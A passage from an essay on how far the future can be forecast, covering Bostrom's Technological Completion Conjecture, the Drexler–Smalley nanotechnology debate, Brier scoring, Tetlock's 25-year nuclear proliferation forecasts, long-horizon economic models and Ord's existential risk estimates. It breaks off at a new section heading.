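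The error in a forecast also stops growing at some point, because the system has a limited range of possible states. A forecast of London's weather a few weeks ahead is no better than a day picked at random from old records, but a day picked from the July records will still be warmer than one picked from January. Similarly, when Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau (2009) ran about 2,500 simulations of the solar system over 5 billion years, they could not predict where Mercury would be, but they found that its orbit became dangerously stretched in about 1 per cent of the runs.

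Growing errors make it impossible to know exactly what will happen, but they can still leave us with a good idea of how often each kind of thing happens, as long as those frequencies stay roughly the same. A meteorologist has records of many past Julys and can expect next July to resemble them. We have no comparable record of past civilisations, and the one we know keeps changing.

### The traveller

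Bostrom denies that the distant future must be harder to predict than the near future. He writes that it may be very hard to say where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, but easy to say that she will be at her destination after five hours. He is right about the traveller, because we know where she is going, she corrects her wrong turns, and she stops when she arrives.

Many physical processes resemble her journey. No physicist can say which atom in a lump of plutonium-239 will decay next, but after ten half-lives, or about 240,000 years, fewer than one atom in a thousand will be left. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and in roughly a billion years it will make the Earth too hot for oceans, whatever the weather does before then. Purposeful processes can work in the same way. Someone watching a grandmaster play a beginner cannot guess the next move but knows who will win. Nobody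 can say what job a baby born today will have at 40, but she will almost certainly be dead by 2200. A discovery about ageing could upset even that forecast, and Popper argued that the growth of scientific knowledge cannot be predicted.

For other processes, a forecaster can correctly predict that they will settle down but cannot know beforehand where. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour. After many thousands of draws the share of red balls hardly changes, but at the start it was equally likely to end up anywhere between none and all. Similarly, a country's early drivers could have kept to either side of the road, but once most drivers keep left, everyone has a reason to do the same.

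Bostrom gives an abstract example of how a prediction can be certain but uninformative. Any closed system with a finite number of possible states must eventually either settle into one of them or start repeating itself. This is certain if the system follows fixed rules, but it doesn't let anyone predict when either will happen or which state to expect.

Human history resembles the traveller only if there is some reason to believe it has a destination. Bostrom suggests that humanity's very long-term future may be relatively easy to predict because natural scientists, particularly cosmologists, can study it. That is true of humanity's physical surroundings. Cosmologists can predict that the stars will eventually burn out, but not whether anybody will still be alive then. Most of what longtermists care about would happen in the hundreds of millions of years between the next century or two and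 the last habitable age of the Earth, and cosmology is little help in predicting what people will do in that time. Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, locates the difficulty instead in making a predictable difference to the far future, which can be hard even where the future itself is easy to predict.

### The Technological Completion Conjecture

Bostrom proposes an end point for technological development. His Technological Completion Conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A technology is possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. Bostrom uses "technology" to mean any useful information that people can pass on through culture. This includes language, double-entry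 bookkeeping and the knowledge of how to build a tractor, but not the tractor itself.

He illustrates this by comparing research effort to sand poured into a large box, which represents all obtainable capabilities. Where you pour determines where the sand piles up first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills. Funding one field and neglecting another changes the order in which capabilities arrive. The neglected ones come later, either by an indirect route or because better instruments have made them easy.

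Bostrom describes two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might need a technology that is physically possible but so difficult that people never manage to develop it, even with unlimited time. Or people might be able to develop the technology but never do so, even though research in general continues. Research might also stop, for instance because civilisation collapses. The conjecture would then still be true, but it could not be used to predict the future, because it applies only if research continues.

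Some historical evidence supports the general idea. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently, and in 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made separately at about the same time. If Alexander Graham Bell had never lived, somebody else would have invented the telephone, as Elisha Gray very nearly did. But such lists contain only things that somebody invented. Possible inventions that nobody ever thought of would count against the conjecture, and no one can list those.

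The conjecture also has no date, so it cannot fail in any particular year. By the standards of the last section, it is a conditional claim that nobody can score. Popper's main complaint against historicists was that they could not imagine the conditions under which their favourite trend would disappear. That complaint does not apply to Bostrom, who lists those conditions. He also predicts what people will be able to do, as Crookes did, and leaves open how they will do it.

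Critics often accuse this kind of thinking of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. Bostrom replies that he does not need a strong form of that view. He holds that technology helps to set "the ground rules within which the games of human civilization get played out", but he accepts that culture, money and individual people affect what gets developed. If history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might come at another time and place, or there might be only a steady trickle of invention. Having a capability also does not determine whether or how people will use it.

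This is a good answer on timing and use, but a weaker defence of the conjecture itself, which denies that a society can continue with science and permanently do without some important capability. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi gave a reason to doubt the conjecture. They interviewed American weapons designers and concluded that much of the skill lies in judgement that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. If a generation passed without anyone designing such weapons, they argued, the knowledge could decay so far that people would have to invent them again. Losing a capability after obtaining it does not strictly refute the conjecture, and a second invention would probably be easier than the first. But the study suggests that keeping a capability takes work, which people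 can decide to stop doing.

The determinism charge is strongest when the conjecture is used to argue against banning a technology. Suppose a government is considering a permanent ban on some dangerous technology, and an adviser says that bans are pointless because every important capability arrives in the end. If the ban would hold, the conjecture is false by the second of Bostrom's two routes, so the adviser has assumed that the ban would fail, which is what he needed to prove.

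### Machines that nobody can build yet

Using the conjecture requires knowing which technologies are possible. Bostrom recommends theoretical applied science for this, a method that has worked before. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for rockets in space. It states that the speed a rocket gains equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its full weight divided by its empty weight. Reaching orbit takes a gain of about 9.4 kilometres per second, counting losses to air and gravity. Burning hydrogen with oxygen can give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket must weigh about 8.5 times as much full as empty. Building such a rocket is difficult but plausible, and it is easier if the rocket drops empty tanks on the way. Anyone who understood this could tell, half a century before the first satellite, that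 spaceflight was possible, though not who would achieve it or when.

Eric Drexler applied the same approach to machines the size of molecules in *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed devices, often called assemblers, that would build things by positioning reactive molecules precisely so that they bond. He did not know how to build one, but he calculated from known physics how the parts would move, vibrate and wear. He left wide safety margins because he wanted to show that some design would work, not to find the best one.

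Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, thought assemblers were impossible. He argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a machine would have to manage many atoms at once to control a chemical reaction, and that the fingers needed to hold them all would be too fat for the space. The fingers would also be sticky, because the atom they were carrying would bond to them and not come off. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins, already assemble molecules without them.

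Smalley and Drexler continued their debate in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley said that if assemblers worked like enzymes, they would need water and so could not make steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that his machines would use mechanical positioning and need no liquid. Smalley thought this would not give enough control to produce the intended reaction. He also accused Drexler of frightening children with stories of self-replicating robots, and by then the exchange contained little chemistry.

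Ribosomes are molecular machines that build complicated molecules to instructions, so the method did refute a blanket denial that such machines are possible. Smalley also had the harder task, since he needed to rule out every possible design and his fingers argument ruled out only one. But Drexler had to show that a whole system would work, and calculations about its parts leave much of that uncertain. If an assembler put one atom in a million in the wrong place, an object of a billion atoms would contain a thousand mistakes, and whether that mattered would depend on the object.

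In *A Matter of Size* (2006), a committee of the US National Research Council reached much the same conclusion. It accepted that theorists could do the calculations, but found that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, the error rates or the speed that such systems would eventually achieve, and it recommended funding experiments. Nobody has since built the general-purpose assembler that Drexler described, so we know that building one is hard but not whether it is possible. Tsiolkovsky's problem was easier because a single equation covered most of what could go wrong in principle.

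### Fossils and short sight

Two chapters in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves and colleagues, approach foresight from outside the study of technology. In "Taking the Long View", the philosopher of biology Rachell Powell looks at longtermism from the standpoint of paleobiology, the study of life through fossils. Fossils are the longest record of large-scale change, and biologists have long argued about how much of that change had to happen. Stephen Jay Gould thought that if the history of life were rerun, the result would be quite different. His opponents point to convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved very similar eyes, for example, and insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved flight.

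Powell examined this dispute in an earlier book, *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), and found evidence on both sides. Basic body plans look like accidents that evolution might not repeat, but some general abilities, including complex perception and thought, seem to have evolved more than once. If human history is similar, we should be better at predicting what people will be able to do than the particular forms it will take. The case of Crookes and nitrogen fits this pattern. Evolution is only an analogy, though, and people, unlike other animals, can respond to forecasts about themselves.

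Researchers disagree about how far the fossil record supports predictions, even about animals. Foster and colleagues used a statistical model of which creatures survived to compare three mass extinctions, and concluded that survival appears to be unpredictable from one extinction to the next. *Oversimplification risks too much*, a published reply, calls this half the story and a pessimistic reading of their own results. It argues that one extinction may not be a simple blueprint for the next, but better methods could still find regularities. If the question is still open for shellfish, with hundreds of millions of years of data, we should be suspicious of confident forecasts about humans.

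Philip Kitcher's chapter, "Coping with Myopia", starts from our limited foresight and belongs to a group of essays on how to benefit the far future despite it. In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher had already argued that we make progress by overcoming problems rather than by moving towards a goal. Doctors can know that curing a disease is an improvement without having a picture of perfect health. In the same way, a generation could solve the problems it can see and leave the next one better able to solve its own, without anybody knowing where this will lead.

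This requires far less prediction than planning for the next million years, and it suits most of what governments do. It is riskier when solving one problem creates another that goes unnoticed. Around 1930 chemists replaced the poisonous gases in refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons, which were safe to breathe. The ozone warnings of the 1970s were about these gases, and governments had time to act on the warnings only because the damage was slow.

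## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Researchers can measure how quickly forecasts about human affairs become less accurate over longer periods, but only if people record precise forecasts and check them later. This has rarely happened for periods of more than ten years. The best test so far uses questionnaires completed in 1988 and 1997 by a few dozen people who studied world politics. Researchers could not score the answers until 2022.

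### How to score a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance that a country will test a nuclear weapon within 25 years. Her Brier score is the squared difference between her probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. She scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if the country tests a weapon in that time, and (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 per cent to every question always scores 0.25.

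Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* but states *f* expects to score *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which equals (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term doesn't depend on what she states, and the first is zero only if she states what she believes. If she believes the probability is 70 per cent, she expects to score 0.21 by saying so and a worse 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

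A good score requires both calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen, and discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 12 out of 100 countries will acquire nuclear weapons. A forecaster who gives every country a 12 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.106, but her forecasts don't show which countries are more likely to acquire them. Another forecaster gives 60 per cent to 15 countries, of which 9 go nuclear, and 3.5 per cent to the other 85, of which 3 do. He is just as well calibrated, but he gets a better score, 0.065, because he can tell the likely countries from the unlikely ones.

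A Brier score therefore means little without a baseline, the score a simple method would have earned on the same questions. In this example, predicting that nothing would ever change scores 0.12, so a score of 0.10 is only slightly better, even though it looks excellent next to 0.25.

When a disaster happens, the Brier score also penalises forecasters who dismissed it only slightly more than those who thought it unlikely. A forecaster who gave it a 10 per cent chance scores 0.81, and one who gave it 0.1 per cent scores 0.998. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them much more, with scores of 2.3 and 6.9. Under this rule, a forecaster who gave the disaster no chance gets an infinitely bad score.

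### Why old forecasts teach so little

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser tried to find out how well people had forecast ten or more years ahead. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that relies on such forecasts. He mainly found that the record is very hard to learn from, and he gave seven reasons why.

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and nobody can say whether this came true without knowing how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is precise enough to check. The figure in 2000 was about 370, and it reached 380 around 2005. But even forecasts that look precise can turn out to be vague. Muehlhauser counts as precise a 1977 forecast that American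 cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. New cars sold that year averaged about 28 in government tests, but all the cars on the road averaged about 22.

When a forecast is vague, the forecaster can name judges to decide later whether it came true. The forecasting website Metaculus did this for a question about whether two groups of inventors would produce convincing evidence of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Huw Price and Carl Shulman were to settle it, and a panel of three physicists would decide if they disagreed. This method takes a lot of effort, and it works less well for a forecast that can't be settled until after the judges have died.

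The information needed to check a precise forecast may also be missing. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources, but neither had figures for exactly that year, so they had to guess.

Forecasters seldom say how confident they are, which makes their calibration hard to judge. Someone who gets half their forecasts right is well calibrated if they were 50 per cent sure of each, but badly overconfident if they were 90 per cent sure. Words such as "likely" are a bad substitute for numbers. In 1961 the US military chiefs told President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against.

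Long-range forecasts also usually lack a baseline for comparison, so it's hard to know whether a successful one was difficult to make. In 1980 a forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, close to the true figure of a little over 6.1 billion. But the population was 4.1 billion in 1975 and growing by about 1.8 per cent a year, and anyone who assumed that this rate would continue would have predicted 6.4 billion.

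Most of the forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them. When one forecasting method appears to beat another, researchers usually can't tell why, because nobody assigned the methods at random and better forecasters may have preferred one of them. Finally, an old exercise may be a poor guide to the forecasts a reader wants to judge. Open Philanthropy's staff, for example, wrote their forecasts quickly as part of grant paperwork, and many concerned events with no obvious base rate.

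For these reasons, we don't know how accurate long-range forecasts are, which is as much a problem for pessimists as for optimists. Muehlhauser complains that both sides argue mostly from anecdotes, with one listing prescient forecasts and the other embarrassing ones.

### Counting hits

A few researchers have systematically reviewed old technology forecasts. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright examined 100 technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications came true, but fewer than half of those in other fields did.

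Kahn and Wiener called their forecasts "very likely" but did not give numerical probabilities. If "very likely" meant 90 per cent, their Brier score would be about 0.17 for computers and communications and worse than 0.41 for everything else. Outside computers and communications, they would have scored better by saying 50 per cent every time. These scores are too harsh if they meant a lower probability, which nobody can now check.

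Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found a similar gap in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), which examined 1990s forecasts of the weapons and equipment armies would have by 2020. They rated the forecasts as quite accurate overall, but much more accurate about technologies that gather and process information than about those that act physically on a target. Both studies covered decades in which computing power got steadily cheaper. Forecasters who assumed this would continue did well without special insight, but they had no equally dependable trend to follow for, say, armour or rocket fuel.

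Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues compared forecasting methods in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013). They found that shorter-range forecasts were more accurate than longer-range ones, that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and that quantitative methods were best for predicting when. Events happened later than forecast about as often as they happened earlier. Muehlhauser considered the study's method unusually transparent and commissioned a follow-up, which Mullins carried out in 2018. It was limited to long-range forecasts and aimed to include at least 400 of them.

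The follow-up shows how much a hit rate can depend on the definition of a hit. Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, and allowed an error of 30 per cent in the timing. A 1975 forecast correctly described which antennas three deep-space stations would have in 1985, but Mullins marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations had had those antennas since 1972. In a 1978 forecast, 55.2 per cent of Canadian women of working age would be employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5 per cent, which most people would call close, but Mullins counted this as a failure too because employment had passed 55 per cent too early. A forecast that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000 got a timing error of zero, although it didn't predict that anything would happen.

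Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the follow-up. He was also unconvinced by the random-guess baseline that both studies used. The collections of forecasts are still useful because somebody could score them again under better rules.

### Bombs and borders over 25 years

The studies of technology had to rely on existing forecasts written for other purposes. Philip Tetlock instead asked experts on politics and economics for numerical probabilities on questions he had designed to be scored. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) mostly covered periods of up to five years. Tetlock and Dan Gardner later wrote that accuracy in that project had "declined toward chance five years out", and people often quote this as proof that long-range forecasting is hopeless.

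Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found that the experts' accuracy declined less over longer periods than he had expected, though even their short-range forecasts were not very accurate. Their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average for forecasts of one or two years, and by about 16 for longer ones, mostly three to five years. The share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts predicted fell from roughly 16 to 13 per cent.

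*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, examines longer-range forecasts from a side project of the same research. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates would declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verified test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered the same question about 21 candidates, mostly the same ones. The second group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change through secession or a dispute with a neighbour.

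Tetlock and colleagues wanted questions that were difficult but not impossible to answer. They asked about things that change slowly, unlike the American presidency, whose holder nobody could name 25 years ahead. They included only countries where change was imaginable, since predicting that Iceland won't build a nuclear weapon takes no expertise. Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 nuclear forecasts concerned a country that did acquire nuclear weapons, a base rate of 12 per cent. Borders changed in 9 of the 40 cases, or 23 per cent.

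Forecasters counted as experts on nuclear proliferation if they reported having worked on it professionally (in 1988) or having written about it (in 1997). The 1988 group included 4 such experts, and the 1997 group included 11, along with 9 experts on borders and secession. The others were highly educated people who mostly knew about other subjects. The average Brier scores were as follows.

| Forecaster | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
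|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on the subject | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| "No change" every time | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| The true base rate every time | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Over all periods, the experts on proliferation scored 0.034 and the non-experts 0.057. On borders, the experts scored 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The last row is a demanding baseline because it uses the actual rate of change, which nobody could have known beforehand. Both groups beat it over 10 and 25 years, though only narrowly for borders at 25 years. Over five years, the proliferation experts did no better than someone who predicted no change anywhere, because almost nothing changed.

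Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that experts would exaggerate dangers that make their own work seem important, but the proliferation experts did this less than the non-experts. When the experts put the chance of proliferation above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the non-experts, so their correct predictions of proliferation did not come simply from predicting it more often.

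In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to three political scientists who had commented on the study, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues measured discrimination separately. For nuclear weapons, this was how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that went nuclear than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The experts scored 98 per cent over 5 years and 97 per cent over 25, while the non-experts fell from 93 to 89 per cent. On borders, both groups fell from 86 to 75 per cent.

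On average, the experts gave India a 75 per cent chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years, North Korea 72 per cent and Pakistan 71 per cent. All three did so. The non-experts gave each of them a little over 50 per cent, and were more worried than the experts about Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Taiwan. Both groups gave Iran about an even chance. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea in 2006.

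### Why expertise helped with bombs

One of the commentators, Daniel Treisman, suggested that expertise helps when events follow a regular pattern that is not too obvious, because experts have no advantage when everyone can see the pattern or when there is none. Building a nuclear weapon takes certain materials and skills and a government that wants one badly enough to put up with sanctions, and a specialist can check these conditions for each country. Borders change for many different local reasons, and few people know much about places as different as Quebec and Eritrea.

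Treisman also noted that economic development makes democracy more likely, and that this effect is easier to predict over a long period than over a short one. Bostrom's traveller is likewise easier to locate at the end of her journey than in the middle. The long-range forecast depends on the link between wealth and democracy lasting, however, and there are few long periods in which to test that.

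Another commentator, Etel Solingen, thought the non-experts had relied on a simple theory that any threatened state able to build a bomb will sooner or later do so. That theory predicts far more nuclear powers than the nine that exist. The forecasts fit her suggestion fairly well, since non-experts gave higher probabilities than experts to six of the eight non-nuclear states the theory covers. Germany and Iran were the exceptions, by small margins.

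### How much the study can bear

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. They had added the long-range questions to a larger project almost as an afterthought, because few people expected to find any skill 25 years ahead. The samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude, and forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and the instructions told them to write 0 for any probability closer to 0 than to 10 per cent, so someone who thought a country had a 4 per cent chance gave the same answer as someone who thought it had none. As a result, 65 per cent of answers were zero. This rounding has little effect on a Brier score but a large effect on a logarithmic one, so the team replaced every 0 with 1 per cent when calculating logarithmic scores.

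The number of forecasts also makes the evidence look larger than it is. The five nuclear successes come from three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea each appear in both years. Seven of the nine border changes involved Ethiopia, Russia or Serbia. If North Korea's government had collapsed in the famine of the 1990s, the experts' record would look noticeably worse, even though they would have known just as much about the country in 1988.

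Tetlock and colleagues tried to allow for this by rescoring the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had acquired a bomb, the experts' lead would have grown slightly. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then acquired one too, the lead would have shrunk but not disappeared. In 1997 the proliferation experts gave a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war within ten years and the non-experts 13 per cent, so the experts scored better when no war came. A nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed that result, giving the experts the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73. Nobody knows whether the experts were right that the risk was low or everyone was lucky.

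A sceptic can also object that the questions were easy. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and concede that they posed "easy questions in a placid period of history". Some of the possible nuclear-weapon states, such as Sweden and Brazil, had already given up their programmes. But the experts kept their lead on the hard cases alone, so easy questions do not explain their whole lead.

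The team proposes that in future studies, believers and sceptics agree beforehand on what would change their minds. A sceptic might expect experts to have no advantage beyond five years, give or take 0.1 on a standard scale of effect sizes. The advantage on proliferation was 0.4, four times that margin. Someone who expected an advantage of 0.2, give or take 0.15, would find the same result only mildly surprising. The sceptic could still answer that proliferation is a rare exception, and the border results support that answer. But he can no longer reasonably claim that skill at 25 years is impossible.

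Averaging several people's forecasts also appears to be an easy way to improve accuracy. In the study, the averages scored better than the typical individual in both subjects and over every period. The gain was largest at 25 years, perhaps because more of the disagreement between forecasters at that range is random error, which tends to cancel out.

### Simple models of the economy

Economists have much longer records than political scientists, so they can test a forecasting method without waiting. They give the method only the data available at some past date and compare its forecast with what happened. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2026) does this for ten kinds of economic data, including growth in income per person, inflation, population growth and interest rates.

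Lunsford and West describe the test in the 2024 version of the paper. They used 136 data series, most of them running from the 1870s to 2020, for countries that are mostly rich today. Starting with 1918, they used the previous 48 years of data to forecast average growth over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, and they repeated this for each later year until the data ran out. Each forecast was a range that would contain the true average about 68 per cent of the time if the method were well calibrated.

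The methods were very simple. One of the better ones assumes that a variable drifts back towards its long-run average:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *m* + *r*(*x*ₜ − *m*) + a random shock

Here *m* is the average and *r* is the fraction of this year's gap from that average that remains next year. If growth averages 2 per cent but is 4 per cent this year, and *r* is 0.25, the forecast for next year is 2.5 per cent. Forecasters who use a random walk instead assume that next year's value will be this year's plus a random shock, with no tendency to return to an average.

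For variables that tend to return to an average, such as growth and inflation, the first method's ranges typically contained the true value 70 per cent of the time at 10 years and 66 per cent at 25. For variables that wander, such as interest rates, the random walk's ranges did so 70 per cent of the time at 10 years and 72 per cent at 25. Results varied widely between countries, particularly at 25 years. Lunsford and West judged no method well calibrated at 50 years for either kind of variable. At that horizon, the first method's ranges for growth and similar variables typically contained the true value 54 per cent of the time, and in a quarter of cases 28 per cent or less.

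A forecaster can make ranges contain the truth more often by widening them. For interest rates and other wandering variables, the random walk's ranges for 25 years ahead were typically more than six times as wide as those of a method that ignores recent values. But the narrower ranges performed far worse, typically containing the truth only 9 per cent of the time. The comparison also shows that no single method suits every variable. For growth, the random walk would produce ranges so wide that they nearly always contained the truth but gave little information.

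These are good results for such simple tools, but they concern realistic ranges for long-run averages, not particular events. None of the methods predicted the Depression or the Second World War. They did well over 25 years because their ranges allowed for shocks of some kind and the countries mostly recovered from them.

The amount of independent evidence also falls quickly as the forecast period grows. Starting a new forecast each year gives 53 forecasts of 50-year growth for each country, but Lunsford and West point out that only two of them cover entirely separate periods. There are at most four separate periods at 25 years and at most ten at 10 years. The failure at 50 years might therefore partly reflect two unusual half-centuries, one of which began just after the First World War.

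### From 25 years to 250

These studies support some modest practices for forecasting the next 25 years. A government that wants to know which of 20 countries is most likely to build a nuclear bomb should ask several proliferation experts and average their answers. To learn which borders will move, it can ask any group of well-informed people. To plan for pensions, it can get a reasonable range for economic growth from a simple model. In each case the forecaster has a list of known possibilities or a long run of data, and is forecasting something that changes slowly.

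If the disputed borders kept changing at the rate of 9 in 40 every 25 years, more than nine in ten would change at least once in 250 years. A forecaster looking 25 years ahead gets most of her answers right by assuming that nothing will change, and then has to pick out a few exceptions. Looking 250 years ahead, she would have to predict where the new borders will be, and perhaps whether states will still exist.

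Someone forecasting 250 years ahead might not even be able to state the right question. Nobody in 1772 could have asked which countries would have nuclear weapons by 2022, because nobody knew that atoms had nuclei. They could have asked about borders, but neither the United States nor Pakistan existed, and Russia, Prussia and Austria were dividing part of Poland that year. An expert on the diplomacy of 1772 would have had a substantial advantage in forecasting the next 25 years, although the French Revolution would have tested it. Probably little of that advantage would have remained in forecasting 2022.

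Tetlock and colleagues extrapolated the scores by fitting a curve to the rise in error between 5 and 25 years and extending it to 100. On this curve, proliferation experts would still easily beat someone who always says 50 per cent at 100 years, while forecasts about borders would lose that advantage soon after 50. They argue that this supports limited generalisation, but that a theory would also be needed. Always saying 50 per cent is also a very weak baseline for rare events, since predicting no change at all scored 0.12 over 25 years.

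Extending the curve to 250 years gives absurd results. Proliferation experts get a Brier score of about 0.17, which would mean that people in 1997 could forecast with some skill which countries would be building nuclear weapons in 2247. Border forecasters get about 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by assigning a probability of 50% to every question. Neither figure is evidence of how accurate 250-year forecasts would be, because the curve was fitted only to the published scores for 5 and 25 years.

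Tetlock and colleagues reply to sceptics that giving no weight to a good record means being certain that the future will break completely with the past. This is a fair reply, and a good record should count for something, since a person who forecast well over 25 years probably reasons more carefully than one who didn't. But their own results show that it may count for little. In 1997 they also asked about the chance of nuclear war over the next 50 and 100 years. The proliferation experts had been much less worried than the non-experts about the first ten years, but their average estimate for the century was 40 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for the non-experts. Individual answers varied widely within each group, but using only the answers of the group with the better record would barely change the average.

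Tests like Lunsford and West's cannot fill the gap either, because 150 years of data contain no 250-year period. Asking more people about the next century, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did, produces forecasts but not yet a record of their accuracy. Tarsney remarks in *Can we predictably improve the far future?* that accurate, non-trivial old predictions reaching more than a century ahead are very hard to find.

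David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt address this problem in "What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?", a chapter in the volume edited by Greaves and colleagues. According to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, an entry in an essay competition about the book, they argue that nonlinear dynamics and incomplete data make it difficult to forecast even decades ahead, let alone centuries. Collecting more data would help with the second difficulty, but only slowly, because 250-year forecasts recorded today cannot be checked until the 2270s.

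## Probabilities for catastrophes that have never happened

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. Because there are no past cases to count, this figure is a credence, or degree of belief. Ord is about as confident that humanity will get through the century with its prospects intact as he would be that a fair die will not land on six.

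Ord put the risk from AI at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, from unforeseen dangers at 1 in 30, and from other man-made risks at 1 in 50. He put nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 each, and all natural disasters together at about 1 in 10,000. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18 per cent, or a little over one in six, and more than half of that comes from AI. Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If they were all wrong by that much in the same direction, the total could be as low as 6 per cent or as high as 47 per cent.

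Waiting a century will not show whether Ord's estimate was right. If humanity survives, he will get a Brier score of 0.03 and a rival who said 1 in 1,000 will get almost exactly zero, but both expected survival. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score them. Any support for the estimate therefore has to come from what people can know now.

### What 200,000 years of survival can show

The best evidence about natural dangers is that people are still here. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this fact to set an upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural causes together. The limit covers causes nobody has discovered, which a list of known hazards would miss.

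If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant *μ*, the chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−*μt*). Fossils from Ethiopia show that modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 87,000, *μt* would be 200,000/87,000, or 2.3, and the chance of lasting that long would be about 10 per cent. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, it would be about one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 (about 1 in 870 per century) and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 (about 1 in 140 per century).

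That 10 per cent is the chance of surviving so long if the yearly risk is 1 in 87,000. It is easy to misread as the chance that the risk is 1 in 87,000 or more. To calculate that second chance, you also need to know how plausible each level of risk seemed before you looked at the fossils. If you began by thinking every yearly rate equally likely, you would end up with a 10 per cent credence in a risk above 1 in 87,000. If you instead began by spreading your credence evenly over orders of magnitude, from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100, you would end up with less than 1 per cent.

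The choice of starting date makes a bigger difference. The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old, and counting from its origin lowers the first ceiling tenfold, to 1 in 870,000 a year. But a genus can outlast most of its species, as *Homo* has outlasted *Homo erectus*. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared their ceilings with extinction rates from the fossil record of other mammals. The highest rate they cite is about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. That is well below the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 but above the ceiling based on the whole genus, so the higher ceiling seems safer to use.

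### Only survivors can look back

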